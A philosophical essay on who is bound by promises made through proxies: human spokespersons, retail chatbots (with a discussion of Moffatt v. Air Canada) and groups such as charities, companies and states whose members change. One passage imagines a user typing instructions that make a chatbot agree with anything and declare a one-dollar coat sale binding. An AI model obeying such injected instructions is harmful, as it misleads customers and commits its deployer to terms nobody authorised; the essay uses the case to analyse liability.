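Suppose the text in Ruth's hand had promised a week's charges, but she said a month's. Ludwig thinks that a principal may disavow anything its spokesperson says beyond what it authorised. If she had a script, it may disavow anything outside the script. If she had discretion, it may disavow anything that clearly contradicts its instructions, as well as details it left to her. In his example, Trump's press secretary Sean Spicer said in 2017 that Hitler "didn't even sink to using chemical weapons", and nobody took the administration to be committed to that.

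The principal can also decide to stand by what she said. Ludwig suggests that its silence may often count as endorsement, if it clearly knows what she said and could have objected. So if the directors saw Ruth on the evening news and didn't correct the figure for weeks, they would lose much of their case for disavowing it.

This rule favors principals. Omar couldn't see the script, and the company had put Ruth in front of the cameras to tell people like him what it would do. If he could reasonably take her word as the company's, apparent authority protects him, though Ludwig's rule wouldn't. That seems fairer, since the company chose Ruth and could have published the text itself. The company could still limit the damage by correcting her the same afternoon, before anyone had spent the money. Spicer's remark is an easier case because it was about history, and nobody had made plans that depended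 on it.

The audience may have no reasonable ground for thinking that the speaker has authority. If an office cleaner tells Omar that the company will pay for a new kitchen, the company owes him nothing unless it ratifies the promise. Under the *Restatement*, a person who claims to act for someone she has no power to bind may herself have to compensate the other party for the resulting loss, unless that party knew she had no authority.

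### Who takes the blame and who pays

In *Proxy Responsibility* (2026), Garcia-Godinez separates blame for a harmful act from the duty to make up for it. He thinks principal and proxy normally share the blame, because the act needed both the principal to authorise it and the proxy to carry it out, and each did so intentionally. If an owner sells a house through an agent and both know that it has a serious defect, the buyer can rightly blame each of them for the whole sale, rather than for half of it. A principal or proxy may have an excuse, such as blameless ignorance of the defect.

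This adds to Ludwig's claim that nobody charges the spokesperson with lying. If Ruth had no reason to doubt the statement about clean water, she has an excuse, though the company may not. If she had seen tests showing that the water was contaminated and read the statement anyway, the false assertion would still be the company's, but people could blame her for knowingly helping to deceive them about their drinking water. Similarly, under the *Restatement*, someone who acts for a principal is liable for her own wrongs, including fraud, even if she was following instructions. She isn't normally a party to a contract she makes for a principal she has named, so customers could sue Ruth over a lie but not over an unpaid refund.

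According to Garcia-Godinez, who owes compensation depends on whether the proxy stayed within her authority. If she did, the principal counts as the act's author and must compensate the people the act harmed. For example, a company that authorises its spokesperson to announce that its products meet legal requirements must pay for any damage the announcement causes. If the proxy exceeds her authority or carelessly ignores her instructions, she becomes the author and owes compensation to the principal. The principal may also be liable if it failed to supervise her.

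This division works well between Ruth and the company, but it doesn't settle whom Omar should ask. The law lets him claim from the company if Ruth appeared to have authority, and the company can then try to recover the money from her. The two approaches give different results in one of Garcia-Godinez's examples. A company forbids its spokeswoman to disclose prices, but she doesn't hear of the change and discloses them. He says the company may argue that it isn't liable, because she acted outside her amended authority. Under the *Restatement*, withdrawing authority takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so the spokeswoman still had actual authority and the company should bear the consequences of not telling her.

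Garcia-Godinez also holds that a principal can authorise only what it could legitimately do itself. Taken strictly, this would mean that a company that ordered its spokesperson to commit fraud hadn't authorised her to do it, and so wasn't the author of the fraud. He can't want that result, since he lists the misinformation that Theranos, a blood-testing company, gave investors among the wrongs for which a corporation may owe compensation. It would be better to say that the company authorised her to speak to the public and answers for what it told her to say.

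If Ruth's job included logging every public promise and she left without recording the promised refund, she also let the company down. Her former employer could reasonably complain to her about that, but it would have to pay Omar first.

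## When a chatbot speaks, whose commitment is it?

If a water company can owe a refund because Ruth read out a statement, a retailer may owe one because its chatbot generated a sentence. Several philosophers think talking machines can be proxies, and that the commitments they seem to make belong to the people or companies behind them. A session's lack of memory would then matter much less, because the retailer still exists on Thursday and can take back a coat. But Ruth accepted her job and understood what she read, and it is unclear whether a machine can be a proxy without doing either.

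### A child sent to the shop

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, proposed the idea of a "speech actant", an original source of messages that need not be a person. Route planners were then a typical example of machines that generate language. A telephone only transmits a message that someone has composed, and a thermometer gives a reading that its designer could have predicted from the temperature. But when someone asks a route planner for the way from Amsterdam to Irkutsk, it generates directions that no engineer composed and that perhaps no human being has ever considered.

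He thinks a machine can compose a message, but a person or a company is responsible for it. He considers it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion, because it can't vouch for its own reliability. In his example, Bart sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to the shop for whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the brands or the exact price, so Lisa has to choose a bag and deal with the shopkeeper. If anyone asks why they bought that flour, Bart has to answer. Lisa can run this errand without being able to run a household, and a machine can likewise speak for someone on a few subjects without general intelligence.

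Bart is responsible because he sent her. Nickel accepts that if nobody plays Bart's role, nobody may be responsible for a machine's words. He also foresaw that companies might exploit the uncertainty. In his example, an automated system sells airline tickets after missing some recent price rises, and the company claims that the sales don't bind it because they didn't reflect its intentions. Nickel expected legal and institutional rules to settle part of such disputes.

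### Speaking for the police

In *What Might Machines Mean?*, Green and Michel (2022) ask what a machine would have to be like to perform speech acts for someone else. They imagine a German municipality with a system called Traffic I, connected to roadside cameras. Traffic I sends a driver a letter telling him to pay 50 euros for travelling at 100 km/h where the limit is 80. They think the letter conveys the information that he owes the money, but they doubt that Traffic I asserts this, because it has no beliefs or objectives.

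The municipality then buys RobotCops, which patrol the hard shoulder and ask speeding drivers to explain themselves. A RobotCop can fine a driver 20 euros or just give a warning, depending on the answer. Green and Michel argue that the best explanation of this behaviour would credit the robots with beliefs and objectives, though not necessarily with consciousness. Many philosophers think a speaker must also have complicated intentions about how the hearer will recognise her intentions. RobotCops don't need these, because they carry out commitments that the police department already has.

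Tax collection works the same way. If a state taxes income at 6 percent, it is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even before anyone writes to her. When a collector writes to her, he turns that general commitment into a particular demand on the state's behalf.

The retailer's return policy resembles the tax rate. It commits the shop to taking back every coat within 30 days, and on Thursday the chatbot applied it to one customer. But when the chatbot said "90 days", that matched no commitment the shop had. If a machine speaks for its principal only when it states the principal's commitments correctly, the shop would never have to answer for its chatbot's mistakes. Green and Michel would presumably reject this, since they say that a tax official who manipulates the figures has lied on behalf of the state. A better test is whether making the statement was part of the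 machine's job. The chatbot's job included answering questions about returns, so by this test it spoke for the shop even though its answer was wrong.

On a broader account by Arora, which Williams and Bayne discuss, even talking clocks and thermometers make proxy assertions, so the chatbot doesn't need beliefs to speak for the shop.

### A conduit or a spokesperson?

Williams and Bayne object that proxy accounts face a dilemma, which they take from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out a script only conveys the principal's assertion. A spokesperson who answers in her own words also makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and other people can sanction her if she has no grounds for them. If a chatbot is like the script reader, proxy accounts leave out much of what it does, such as interpreting new questions and giving reasons for its answers. If it is like the spokesperson,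 it must have understanding, beliefs and something to lose, and philosophers dispute whether chatbots have these.

Traffic I avoids the dilemma because it contributes so little that "conduit" describes it fully. RobotCops would avoid it by having the beliefs that a spokesperson needs, but Green and Michel knew of no such machine that had been built. A retailer's chatbot is harder to classify because it composes its own answers and it is unclear whether it has beliefs.

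The dilemma is a serious problem for explaining what the chatbot is doing, but less so for the customer, who wants to know who has to answer for the 90 days. If Nickel is right that one party can compose a message and another can answer for it, the chatbot's sentence can commit the shop even if the chatbot believes nothing. Likewise, the investor in Ludwig's example buys shares that only his agent picked.

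The shop chose to let software answer customers in its name, even if nobody there chose the sentence. Unlike the customer, it can test, restrict or remove that software.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its chatbot said, without using any theory of proxies. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline didn't accept such requests after travel. Moffatt booked return flights at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading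 words", but the airline still didn't pay the refund.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The well-known claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity comes from the tribunal member, who said the argument implied it and called it "a remarkable submission". Taken literally, the argument would also have freed the airline from responsibility for what its human clerks told passengers. The tribunal member held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, and that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

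He did not treat the answer as a promise and enforce it. The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation, which required Moffatt to prove five things:

- The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement.
- This reliance caused a loss.

The airline owed its customer a duty of care because of their commercial relationship. It had been negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The link to the correct page didn't excuse the airline, since Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website more than another. The airline also appealed to its contract terms, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

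Moffatt had paid $1,630.36 in Canadian dollars, and the tribunal calculated that the flights should have cost $979.48. The difference of $650.88 made up most of the $812 award, and the rest was interest and fees. The damages were meant to put Moffatt in the position of someone the airline had not misled. They also matched what Moffatt would have received if the airline had honoured the chatbot's answer, though in other cases the two amounts can be very different.

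This was a small claim, and the airline presented little evidence. It didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the decision doesn't establish how a tribunal would treat one built on a large language model. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, describes the ruling as an incremental development of earlier law, which had focused on liability for pre-programmed tools. But the tribunal's main argument, that a company is responsible for everything on its website, applies whether a programmer wrote the answer or a model generated it.

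### Is the shop bound by "90 days"?

Negligent misrepresentation would help the customer with the coat less than it helped Moffatt. By Thursday she had owned the coat for five weeks, so the shop's 30-day return period had already ended when she asked on Monday. The answer was false, but she didn't lose the chance to return the coat by relying on it. If she had asked in the second week and then waited because of the answer, she would have lost a refund. As it is, she has to argue that the shop committed itself on Monday to taking the coat back.

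She argues that the shop put the chatbot on its website to answer questions about returns, and that 90 days is a believable period. She couldn't have known that the chatbot had no power to extend the policy. Apparent authority protects people who deal with human agents in such situations, and its reason applies here too, because the shop's own conduct led her to take the chatbot's answer as the shop's.

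The shop can fairly reply that the chatbot was describing the shop's policy, not offering the customer special terms. A clerk who misreads the policy doesn't change it. If the clerk had offered to extend the period for this customer, the shop would find it much harder to refuse.

Even if the shop needn't take the coat back, it has to answer for the false claim. If the customer asks where the 90 days came from, she is entitled to have the staff defend the figure or withdraw it.

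The promise to flag the customer's case is simpler. The chatbot made it on the shop's behalf, and the clerk can still flag the case on Thursday if the customer shows her a screenshot. The shop would then be keeping the promise a little late, even though no session retains it. Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and the chatbot's memory played no part in the decision.

The commitment belongs to the retailer that deployed the chatbot, not to the developer that trained the model. Green and Michel credit Nickel with the insight that machines produce speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them, but in their own example the robots speak for the police department that deployed them. A rival shop that accepts returns for 60 days might use the same model, and the developer can't be committed to both return periods. The developer also didn't sell the coats, so it can't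 take them back. If the model is less reliable than the developer advertised, that is a matter between the developer and the retailer.

The developer may still be to blame for some falsehoods. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer that pays the engineers of a car navigation system to misstate the fastest route, so that drivers pass its stores. He thinks such directions are insincere by design. If a developer secretly trained its model to recommend one brand of coat, customers could still complain to the retailer whose chatbot recommended it, but the developer would deserve most of the blame for deceiving them.

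### Disclaimers, tricks and history questions

Suppose the shop had put a notice above the chat window that read "Answers may contain mistakes." The customer would know that some answers are wrong but not which ones, and the shop would still be inviting her to ask. The decision in Moffatt's case mentions no such notice. But the tribunal did say that the airline hadn't explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another, so a vague warning might not have saved it. A notice that the chatbot can't extend the return period would be much more effective, because the customer would then know about a particular limit on the chatbot's authority.

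A shop could go further and disown everything its chatbot says. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) argues that the "assertions" of machines can justify a belief or an action only if one or more people accept responsibility for them. If this is right, disowning every answer would leave customers no reason to consult the chatbot.

In another case, a user types in a page of instructions that make the chatbot agree with whatever he writes. It then tells him that he can have a $400 coat for one dollar and that the offer is binding. The shop doesn't owe him the coat, because he can't reasonably believe that it wants to sell at that price. This is like slipping his own page into Ruth's statement and then claiming that the water company had promised him a new car. But a surprisingly low price isn't always a sign of trickery. The passenger in Nickel's example, who buys a ticket on a day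 when the system has missed a price rise, has done nothing wrong and may have no way of noticing the error, so the airline would have a much weaker case against him.

Another customer asks the shop's chatbot when the French Revolution began, and it tells her 1798. She can complain that it is unreliable, but she can't expect the returns desk to defend the date, because the shop never presented it as a source on French history. It would be different if the chatbot had told her that a coat was woven in Scotland. That is also a claim about the past, but she might buy the coat because of it, and the shop should answer for what it tells people about its goods.

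### Advice from a developer's own assistant

Many people ask such questions of a general-purpose assistant that its developer offers to the public. The developer is then also the deployer, but Williams and Bayne argue that typical conversations with such assistants have no clear principal. Software generates the replies with no person directly involved. In Green and Michel's example, the police department endorses what its machines tell drivers, but it is much less plausible that a developer endorses everything its assistant generates about taxes, medicine and the French Revolution.

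Suppose the customer had asked an assistant of this kind how long she had to return her coat, and it had answered 90 days. The retailer wouldn't be bound by that answer, because it had done nothing to make her think the assistant spoke for it. The developer wouldn't owe her a refund either, since it doesn't sell coats and has probably never considered this shop's return policy.

Developers still bear some responsibility. If the assistant tells a user what her subscription costs, it is answering a question about the developer's own business, just as the retailer's chatbot did. A developer that sells its assistant as a source of tax advice also comes closer to vouching for what the assistant says about tax.

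In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that proxy accounts leave nobody responsible for much of what a chatbot says. He imagines Alexa 2.0, a future version of Amazon's assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But if Alexa wrongly tells him the sun is shining, or fails to turn on the oven at six, Löhr thinks it would be unreasonable to hold Amazon responsible. Alexa is still learning, and nobody at Amazon controls its individual remarks. Amazon would be liable for a defective product only if the mistakes continued after Alexa should have learned to avoid them.

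The appeal to learning isn't convincing. A trainee clerk is still learning too, yet the shop is responsible for what she tells customers. The appeal also doesn't apply to the retailer's chatbot, whose weights stay fixed however many customers use it. Löhr's sunshine example is more persuasive, but that is because Amazon may never have agreed to vouch for such remarks.

Löhr also points out that when people create an obligation by speaking, they owe it to someone in particular. If he promises to mow your lawn, you can hold him to it in a way that a stranger can't. He thinks a company's general responsibility for its product can't replace this relation. But a deployer can often have such a relation with the user. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because he was its customer, and the retailer owes the woman with the coat an answer for the same reason. With a general-purpose assistant, such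 a relation is harder to find. Someone who loses money by following its advice about a rental deposit may be able to blame the developer for releasing an unreliable product, but it is doubtful that anyone owes her a defence of the particular sentence she relied on.

### What Ruth can do and a chatbot can't

The comparison with a spokesperson fails in several ways even when the chatbot has a clear principal. The water company could brief Ruth before she met the reporters, and she could ask about anything she didn't understand. A retailer briefs its chatbot in a way, through standing instructions that its software sends with every message. But the retailer can't rely on the chatbot to notice that the instructions don't cover lost receipts and ask how to handle them before the shop opens.

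Ruth could also have resigned, or refused to read the statement if she knew it was false. Chatbots decline some requests because their developers train them to, but a chatbot never accepted the job of speaking for the shop and can't leave it.

Finally, people can blame Ruth if she knowingly helps to deceive them. A chatbot can't share the blame or pay anyone, and a retailer doesn't punish it by replacing it.

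A chatbot can't be held responsible for what it says, which is a reason for the company using it as a proxy to owe more, even if the company might argue that it should owe less because it can't fully control the machine. If Ruth had exceeded her authority and the water company had disowned her promise, Omar could at least have tried to recover his loss from her. If the retailer disowns its chatbot, the customer has no other representative of the retailer to turn to.

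The retailer also has less chance to correct mistakes. The directors of the water company could watch Ruth on the evening news and put out a correction. A chatbot may give thousands of customers different answers in private, and the retailer's silence can't count as endorsing an answer that nobody there has read. But the retailer can keep the transcripts and have staff check a sample, and if it never did, it would have a poor excuse for not knowing what the chatbot said.

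### Is anything left for the session itself?

Ruth has her own duty to represent the company faithfully, and Monday's session might seem to have had a similar duty to report the return policy correctly. While the chat was open, the customer could have questioned the 90-day figure, and the chatbot could have checked the policy page and corrected itself. But the correction would have mattered because it withdrew the shop's claim. If the session also made a claim of its own, it could do nothing about that claim after the customer closed the window, and on Butlin and Viebahn's view it never had anything to lose by being wrong.

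Some of what a chatbot generates has nothing to do with its principal. Suppose the customer mentioned on Monday that her dog was having an operation on Friday, and the chatbot replied, "I promise I'll be thinking of you both." If Ruth said this to a reporter, the promise would be hers, not the water company's. The shop didn't promise to think about the dog either, and Monday's session won't be running on Friday.

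Löhr thinks such cases force us either to extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots or to admit that we have no language for what they do. But we already have ways to describe many utterances that bind nobody. Green and Michel mention a sleep-talker who says "I promise to visit you" without making a promise, and an actor who says on stage that he knew Yorick without asserting it. The chatbot's reply has the form of a promise and may comfort the customer, but it can likewise leave her with nobody to hold to it on Friday.

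## How do groups keep commitments when their members change?

The shop can answer on Thursday for what its chatbot promised a customer on Monday because the shop still exists, and it would still exist if all its staff had resigned on Tuesday. This is puzzling if a shop is only the people in it, because replacing them all would then replace the party that made the promise.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit approach the puzzle through group decision-making and argue that a group can be an agent in its own right. For them, an agent has goals, forms a picture of its situation, and acts on that picture to reach its goals. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, gives the simple example of a robot that stands fallen bottles upright. It detects a bottle on its side and adjusts its position and grip to suit the bottle's distance and size.

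A group can do something similar if its procedures turn what members know into decisions that fit together, and the members carry them out. Many people act together without such procedures. When strangers on a beach form a human chain to save a drowning child, nothing settles what they would have done if the child had been stuck on a cliff instead. A company, a church or a club has standing procedures for making such decisions and can keep using them, as Pettit says, "robustly over changes in or of its personnel".

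### Three trustees and a roof

In an invented example, a charity owns a village hall. The charity is a company, so its three trustees, Asha, Bill and Cora, aren't personally liable for its debts. They have to judge two claims: p, that the hall needs a new roof, and q, that the charity can afford one. All three agree that the charity should replace the roof if and only if both claims are true. They decide by majority vote.

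| | p: the hall needs a new roof | q: the charity can afford one | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bill | Yes | No | No |
| Cora | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each trustee's answers are consistent. Bill and Cora both reject the claim that the charity needs a new roof and can afford one, Bill because he thinks the charity can't afford it and Cora because she thinks the old roof will do. But the charity accepts that it needs a new roof, accepts that it can afford one, and rejects the combined claim, which is a contradiction.

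This can happen because two majorities needn't contain the same people. If a fraction *a* of the members accept p and a fraction *b* accept q, the fraction who accept both may be as low as *a* + *b* − 1. Here that is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1 = 1/3, because only Asha accepts both. A majority for "p and q" is certain only if *a* + *b* is more than 3/2, for example if more than three quarters of the members accept each claim.

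With three claims, a majority can support each claim even when every member rejects the conclusion. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, describes three workers who own their company and are considering whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They should do it if the danger is serious, the protection would work and they can bear the loss. Each claim wins by two votes to one, but all three workers oppose the sacrifice because each rejects a different claim.

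Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager had already noticed it in courts. Most judges in a case may find that a defendant's negligence caused an injury, and most may find that he had a duty of care, even though only a minority find him liable.

The trustees could vote only on p and q and accept whatever follows from them. The charity would then replace the roof although two of its three trustees think it shouldn't. Or they could keep the vote against replacing the roof and give up p or q, even though a majority accepts each. Requiring unanimity would prevent the contradiction, but the trustees would often reach no decision.

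A different voting rule wouldn't remove the problem. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure for judging connected claims like these can guarantee group judgments that are both complete and consistent if it allows members to hold any consistent set of views, gives every member equal weight and treats every claim in the same way.

A group that wants consistent views therefore has to accept that its views will sometimes differ from those of most, or even all, of its members. This is Pettit's main reason for counting such a group as an agent in addition to its members. He doesn't think anything mysterious is involved, because two charities whose trustees had the same opinions and accepted the same procedure would reach the same judgments.

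### The same votes over three meetings

The trustees might never consider the two claims side by side. In March they vote that the hall needs a new roof, and in June that the charity can afford one. The secretary minutes both decisions and tells the playgroup that rents the hall, which then turns down a room elsewhere. In September the trustees vote two to one against replacing the roof, though none of them has changed their mind since March or acted in bad faith.

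Pettit thinks groups with a purpose can hardly avoid this. At a single meeting, members may support a decision for different reasons, so the group has no agreed reasons that the decision could contradict. But a group that meets regularly builds up a record of decisions, and sooner or later that record determines how the group should answer a new question. He imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes, in June to spend more on defence, and in September to spend more on other things. The members who oppose higher taxes would each cut something, so their own views are consistent, but they would cut different things, so the party cuts nothing.

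Pettit says the party would become a "laughing-stock". An opinion poll might find the same combination of views among the public, but nobody could reproach the public for it, because the public has no procedure for making its opinions consistent and hasn't committed to doing so.

He concludes that a group must usually let its earlier decisions settle later ones. It may sometimes reverse a decision, but if it did so whenever a new vote went the other way, nobody could rely on its decisions. In September the trustees should therefore either order the roof or openly reconsider what they decided in March or June. If they now think the charity can't afford a roof, they should record the change in the minutes and tell the playgroup, so it can look for another room.

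Pettit's argument explains only part of what the charity may owe. It shows that an inconsistent group can't pursue its purposes well or keep the respect of members and outsiders. This gives the charity a reason to be consistent, but that reason would be weak if the charity could break its word without anyone finding out. If the trustees had promised the playgroup a new roof by winter, the playgroup would have a claim until it released the charity from the promise, whether or not the charity's reputation was at risk.

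The theory identifies a party that the promise can bind. For Pettit, a person is an agent that can declare its beliefs and intentions and then be held to them, which is close to what Marsili means by accountability. The charity meets this test, although Pettit concedes that group persons are of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety".

### Reading the old minutes

By the following spring, Asha, Bill and Cora have retired and three new trustees have replaced them. The playgroup is still waiting for the roof it was promised. Pettit notes that a group has no memory of its own, although it can use what its members remember. The new trustees can no longer draw on what the old ones remember, so they depend on the minutes.

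They also have to read the minutes as a record of their own group's decisions. A new trustee who reads them as a report of what three strangers decided may see no reason to telephone a roofer. Pettit argues that the members of a group have to think of its past statements as what "we" said. He compares this to learning what someone called PP believes, which gives you no reason to revise your own beliefs until you realise that you are PP. KC, the man with amnesia, would similarly have had to recognise the promise in his notebook as his own. The new trustee, however, didn't make the promise in the minutes, and it concerns her only because she has joined the body that did.

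Pettit thinks that every member of a group, whether she founded it or joined later, has to go along knowingly with what the group requires of her, but she may do so unwillingly. Someone who takes a job to avoid starving is still one of the people who make up the company.

### Who is bound once the founders have gone?

Not everyone accepts that groups are agents in addition to their members. In *Accounting for groups*, Alexander and Morley (2021) argue that the conditions in List and Pettit's theorem don't describe groups in general. They studied a real regulatory board that violated the conditions in ways they could explain by looking at its individual members. If they are right, the theorem is a poor proof that group minds exist. But the playgroup mainly needs to know who has to replace the roof now that the people who promised to do it have left, and the answer may not depend on whether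 group minds exist.

Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher of groups, starts with two people out for a walk together. Each has openly shown that she is ready to walk with the other, and this makes them jointly committed. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Gilbert (2022) says that each then needs the other's agreement to leave early. If one wanders off without a word, the other is entitled to rebuke her, whereas someone who had decided to walk alone could change her mind whenever she liked. Gilbert calls jointly committed people a "plural subject", though she doesn't mean that they form a new centre of consciousness.

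On this view, Bill couldn't have escaped the charity's decision by announcing that he no longer accepted it. But the obligations Gilbert describes hold between the trustees. If all three had agreed to forget about the roof, the playgroup could still have complained about them, though they couldn't have complained about one another. The playgroup's claim therefore needs further explanation, perhaps that the trustees were jointly committed to keeping the promises they made as a body.

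After the founders leave, whether the commitment survives depends on how their successors joined. According to a review of Gilbert's book *A Theory of Political Obligation*, people can show their readiness to commit through a series of actions over time as well as by declaring it. A new trustee who attends meetings and signs cheques could become a party to the existing commitment in this way. If the trustees retire one at a time, a chain of overlapping members connects the latest trustees with the first, much as overlapping memories connected Reid's general with the schoolboy who robbed the orchard. The chain breaks if all three resign before anyone new has joined.

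The American philosopher Peter French gave more weight to an organisation's structure. In 1979 he argued that a corporation is a moral person because it has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of posts and their powers and a set of rules for recognising which decisions count as the corporation's own. French also distinguished aggregates from conglomerates, as Pfeiffer (1990) explains. A mob is an aggregate, so it becomes a different mob when its membership changes. A conglomerate is an organisation that remains the same one even when its members change.

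French can therefore say that the charity still owes the roof even if all three trustees resign together, because its posts and rules remain. His answer is less clear if the posts and rules change too. Charities rewrite their constitutions, and nobody thinks this cancels their debts. He could reply that the old rules specify how to adopt new ones, so the new constitution is itself a decision of the charity. That reply wouldn't cover changes that break the old rules, such as a coup.

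Ludwig thinks a spokesperson has her power because people accept her in that role, and explains corporations in a similar way. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), Ludwig argues that when we talk about what a corporation does, we are really talking about what people do in its roles, which different people fill over time. We needn't credit the corporation with a mind of its own. On this view, "the US Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that segregation was constitutional" is about what the people who were then its members did together. Similarly, "the charity owes the playgroup a roof" would mean, roughly, that whoever fills the trustees' posts has to use the charity's money to provide one.

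This deflationary view doesn't weaken the commitment. The duty to arrange the roof came with Asha's post, so it passed to her successor when she retired. The Supreme Court's commitments may also depend little on whether the Court has a mind of its own, since judges today follow rulings by judges who died long ago either way. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* proposes a way to test whether it has one, using cases in which the Court faced a discursive dilemma. If judges in later cases gave equal weight to reasons that most justices supported and to stated premises that only a minority supported, this would suggest that the Court had a mind of its own. If they gave more weight to the majority's reasons, this would suggest that the Court's views reduce to those of its members.

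Ludwig's account has more trouble with empty posts. If all the trustees die in a road accident and nobody replaces them for two months, his view seems to imply that nobody owes the playgroup anything in the meantime. Pettit has the same difficulty, since he holds that a group can't exist without members. Yet the charity still has its hall and bank account, and the debt would still stand when new trustees took over.

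Ludwig could answer that the wider public still accepts the legal rules that will require the next trustees to pay. Some philosophers say instead that organisations are abstract artefacts, which can exist for a time without any members. On both views, the commitment rests on something that lasts through the gap between trustees, and no trustee has to remember the promise.

### States that outlast their governments

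In October 1943 Winston Churchill told the House of Commons that Britain had asked Portugal for the use of facilities in the Azores, relying on a treaty the two countries had signed in 1373. Portugal agreed. Since 1373 Portugal had changed from a monarchy to a republic, and Britain's parliament had gained the power to remove a government. Later agreements had renewed the alliance several times, so the two foreign ministries could rely on more than the original treaty.

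Ludwig observes that people say the United States has entered into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it, though strictly the Senate consents and the president ratifies. The obligation then belongs to the country and doesn't expire with the senators' terms. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) requires states to carry out their treaties in good faith, and generally bars them from using domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. A new government can't refuse to comply with a treaty merely because its opponents signed it.

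A group can often withdraw from a commitment, however. In November 2019 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the Paris climate agreement, but it remained a party for another year because the agreement requires a year's notice. The new government had changed the country's policy in the open way that Pettit recommends, and other countries had time to adjust.

A state's commitments can survive even a coup. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, and his government fell two years later. The restored government passed a law cancelling many of his contracts, and Britain objected on behalf of a bank and an oil company. The arbitrator, William Howard Taft, held in 1923 that Tinoco had really governed the country, so his government's acts could bind Costa Rica. But Taft rejected the bank's main claim, because the bank should have known that Tinoco would use the money for himself.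 He also found the oil company's concession invalid, because Tinoco's government had granted it without the approval its own constitution required.

French's account fits the decision about oil, which depended on the rules for making a valid decision. It fits the rest less well, because Tinoco had overthrown the old decision structure and the government that followed overthrew his. Taft attributed the commitments to the state of Costa Rica, whose territory, population and public offices lasted through both changes.

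### Contracts that nobody remembers

In 1648 a Dutch water board borrowed 1,000 guilders for work on a river and promised to pay interest for ever. Yale University bought the bond in 2003, and in 2015 it collected about 136 euros in overdue interest from the board's modern successor. Nobody there could remember the loan, but Yale had the document, and the board had the money and staff to make the payment. A creditor's record can therefore be enough to preserve a group's commitment, provided that the group still has an office where someone will honour it.

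Sometimes both sides lose the record of a commitment. In the mid-twentieth century, many American manufacturers bought liability insurance that covered harm occurring during the policy period, even if the claim came decades later. When former workers fell ill from asbestos, some companies couldn't find their old policies, and the insurers couldn't always find them either. Investigators known as insurance archaeologists search for traces of these policies in ledgers, invoices and letters, and American courts can accept these documents as evidence of what a lost policy contained.

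An institution can also keep a record of a commitment but lose the knowledge needed to fulfil it. The US agency that maintains nuclear warheads undertook to refurbish an ageing type of warhead for the navy. The work required a secret material known as Fogbank. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported that the agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and that almost all the staff who knew how had since retired or left. The agency had to work out the process again, and the first refurbished warheads were late. A written contract preserves an obligation, but fulfilling it may also require manuals, equipment and people who have had time to train their successors.

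### What a buyer takes over

When two companies merge, the merged company normally takes over the debts and contracts of both. If one company only buys another's factory and inventory, the seller usually keeps its debts and can pay them out of the price it received. American courts make exceptions and hold the buyer liable if it agreed to take on the debts, if the sale was really a merger, if the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or if the sale was a fraud on creditors.

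These exceptions didn't help Herbert Ray, who fell from a defective ladder in 1969. The company that made it had sold its business the year before and then dissolved. The buyer went on making the same ladders under the same name, with the same equipment and many of the same staff. In *Ray v. Alad Corporation* (1977), the Supreme Court of California held the buyer liable. It reasoned partly that the sale had left Ray almost no chance of compensation from the original company, and partly that a buyer who profits from an old company's good name should also bear the burdens that go with it. Most other American states have not adopted this rule.

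Ray's claim concerned an injury rather than a broken promise, but it also raises the question of who inherits an obligation. The buyer had its own directors and legal structure, and had never agreed to accept liability for that ladder. Gilbert, French and Ludwig would each find it hard to say that the original company still existed. The court didn't need to find that it did, because it could hold a different company liable on grounds of fairness. An obligation can therefore pass to a business's new owner even if the group that first incurred it no longer exists.

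### When nobody takes over

If the charity decides to close, somebody has to collect what others owe it, pay its debts and pass on whatever remains. The playgroup can make its claim during this process. But once the charity has dissolved, its money has run out and no other body has taken over the hall or the charity's debts, nobody has to provide a roof. The playgroup may still have the letter in which the charity promised one, which proves that the charity owed it but doesn't oblige anyone else to provide it.

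In the United Kingdom, a court can restore a dissolved company to the register, generally within six years, or at any time if someone wants to claim damages for personal injury. The law then treats the company as if it had existed all along. People who became ill years after their employer closed have used this procedure to claim on its old insurance. The company doesn't have to reopen or hire anyone, since the claimant only needs a defendant whose insurer will pay.

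Asha and the other former trustees don't inherit the charity's promise. They may feel bad about the playgroup and pay for a roof themselves, but this would be a gift. If they had emptied the charity's account and closed the charity to avoid paying, the playgroup could blame them personally, and a court might order them to return the money.

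## Do the many sessions of one chatbot form a group agent?

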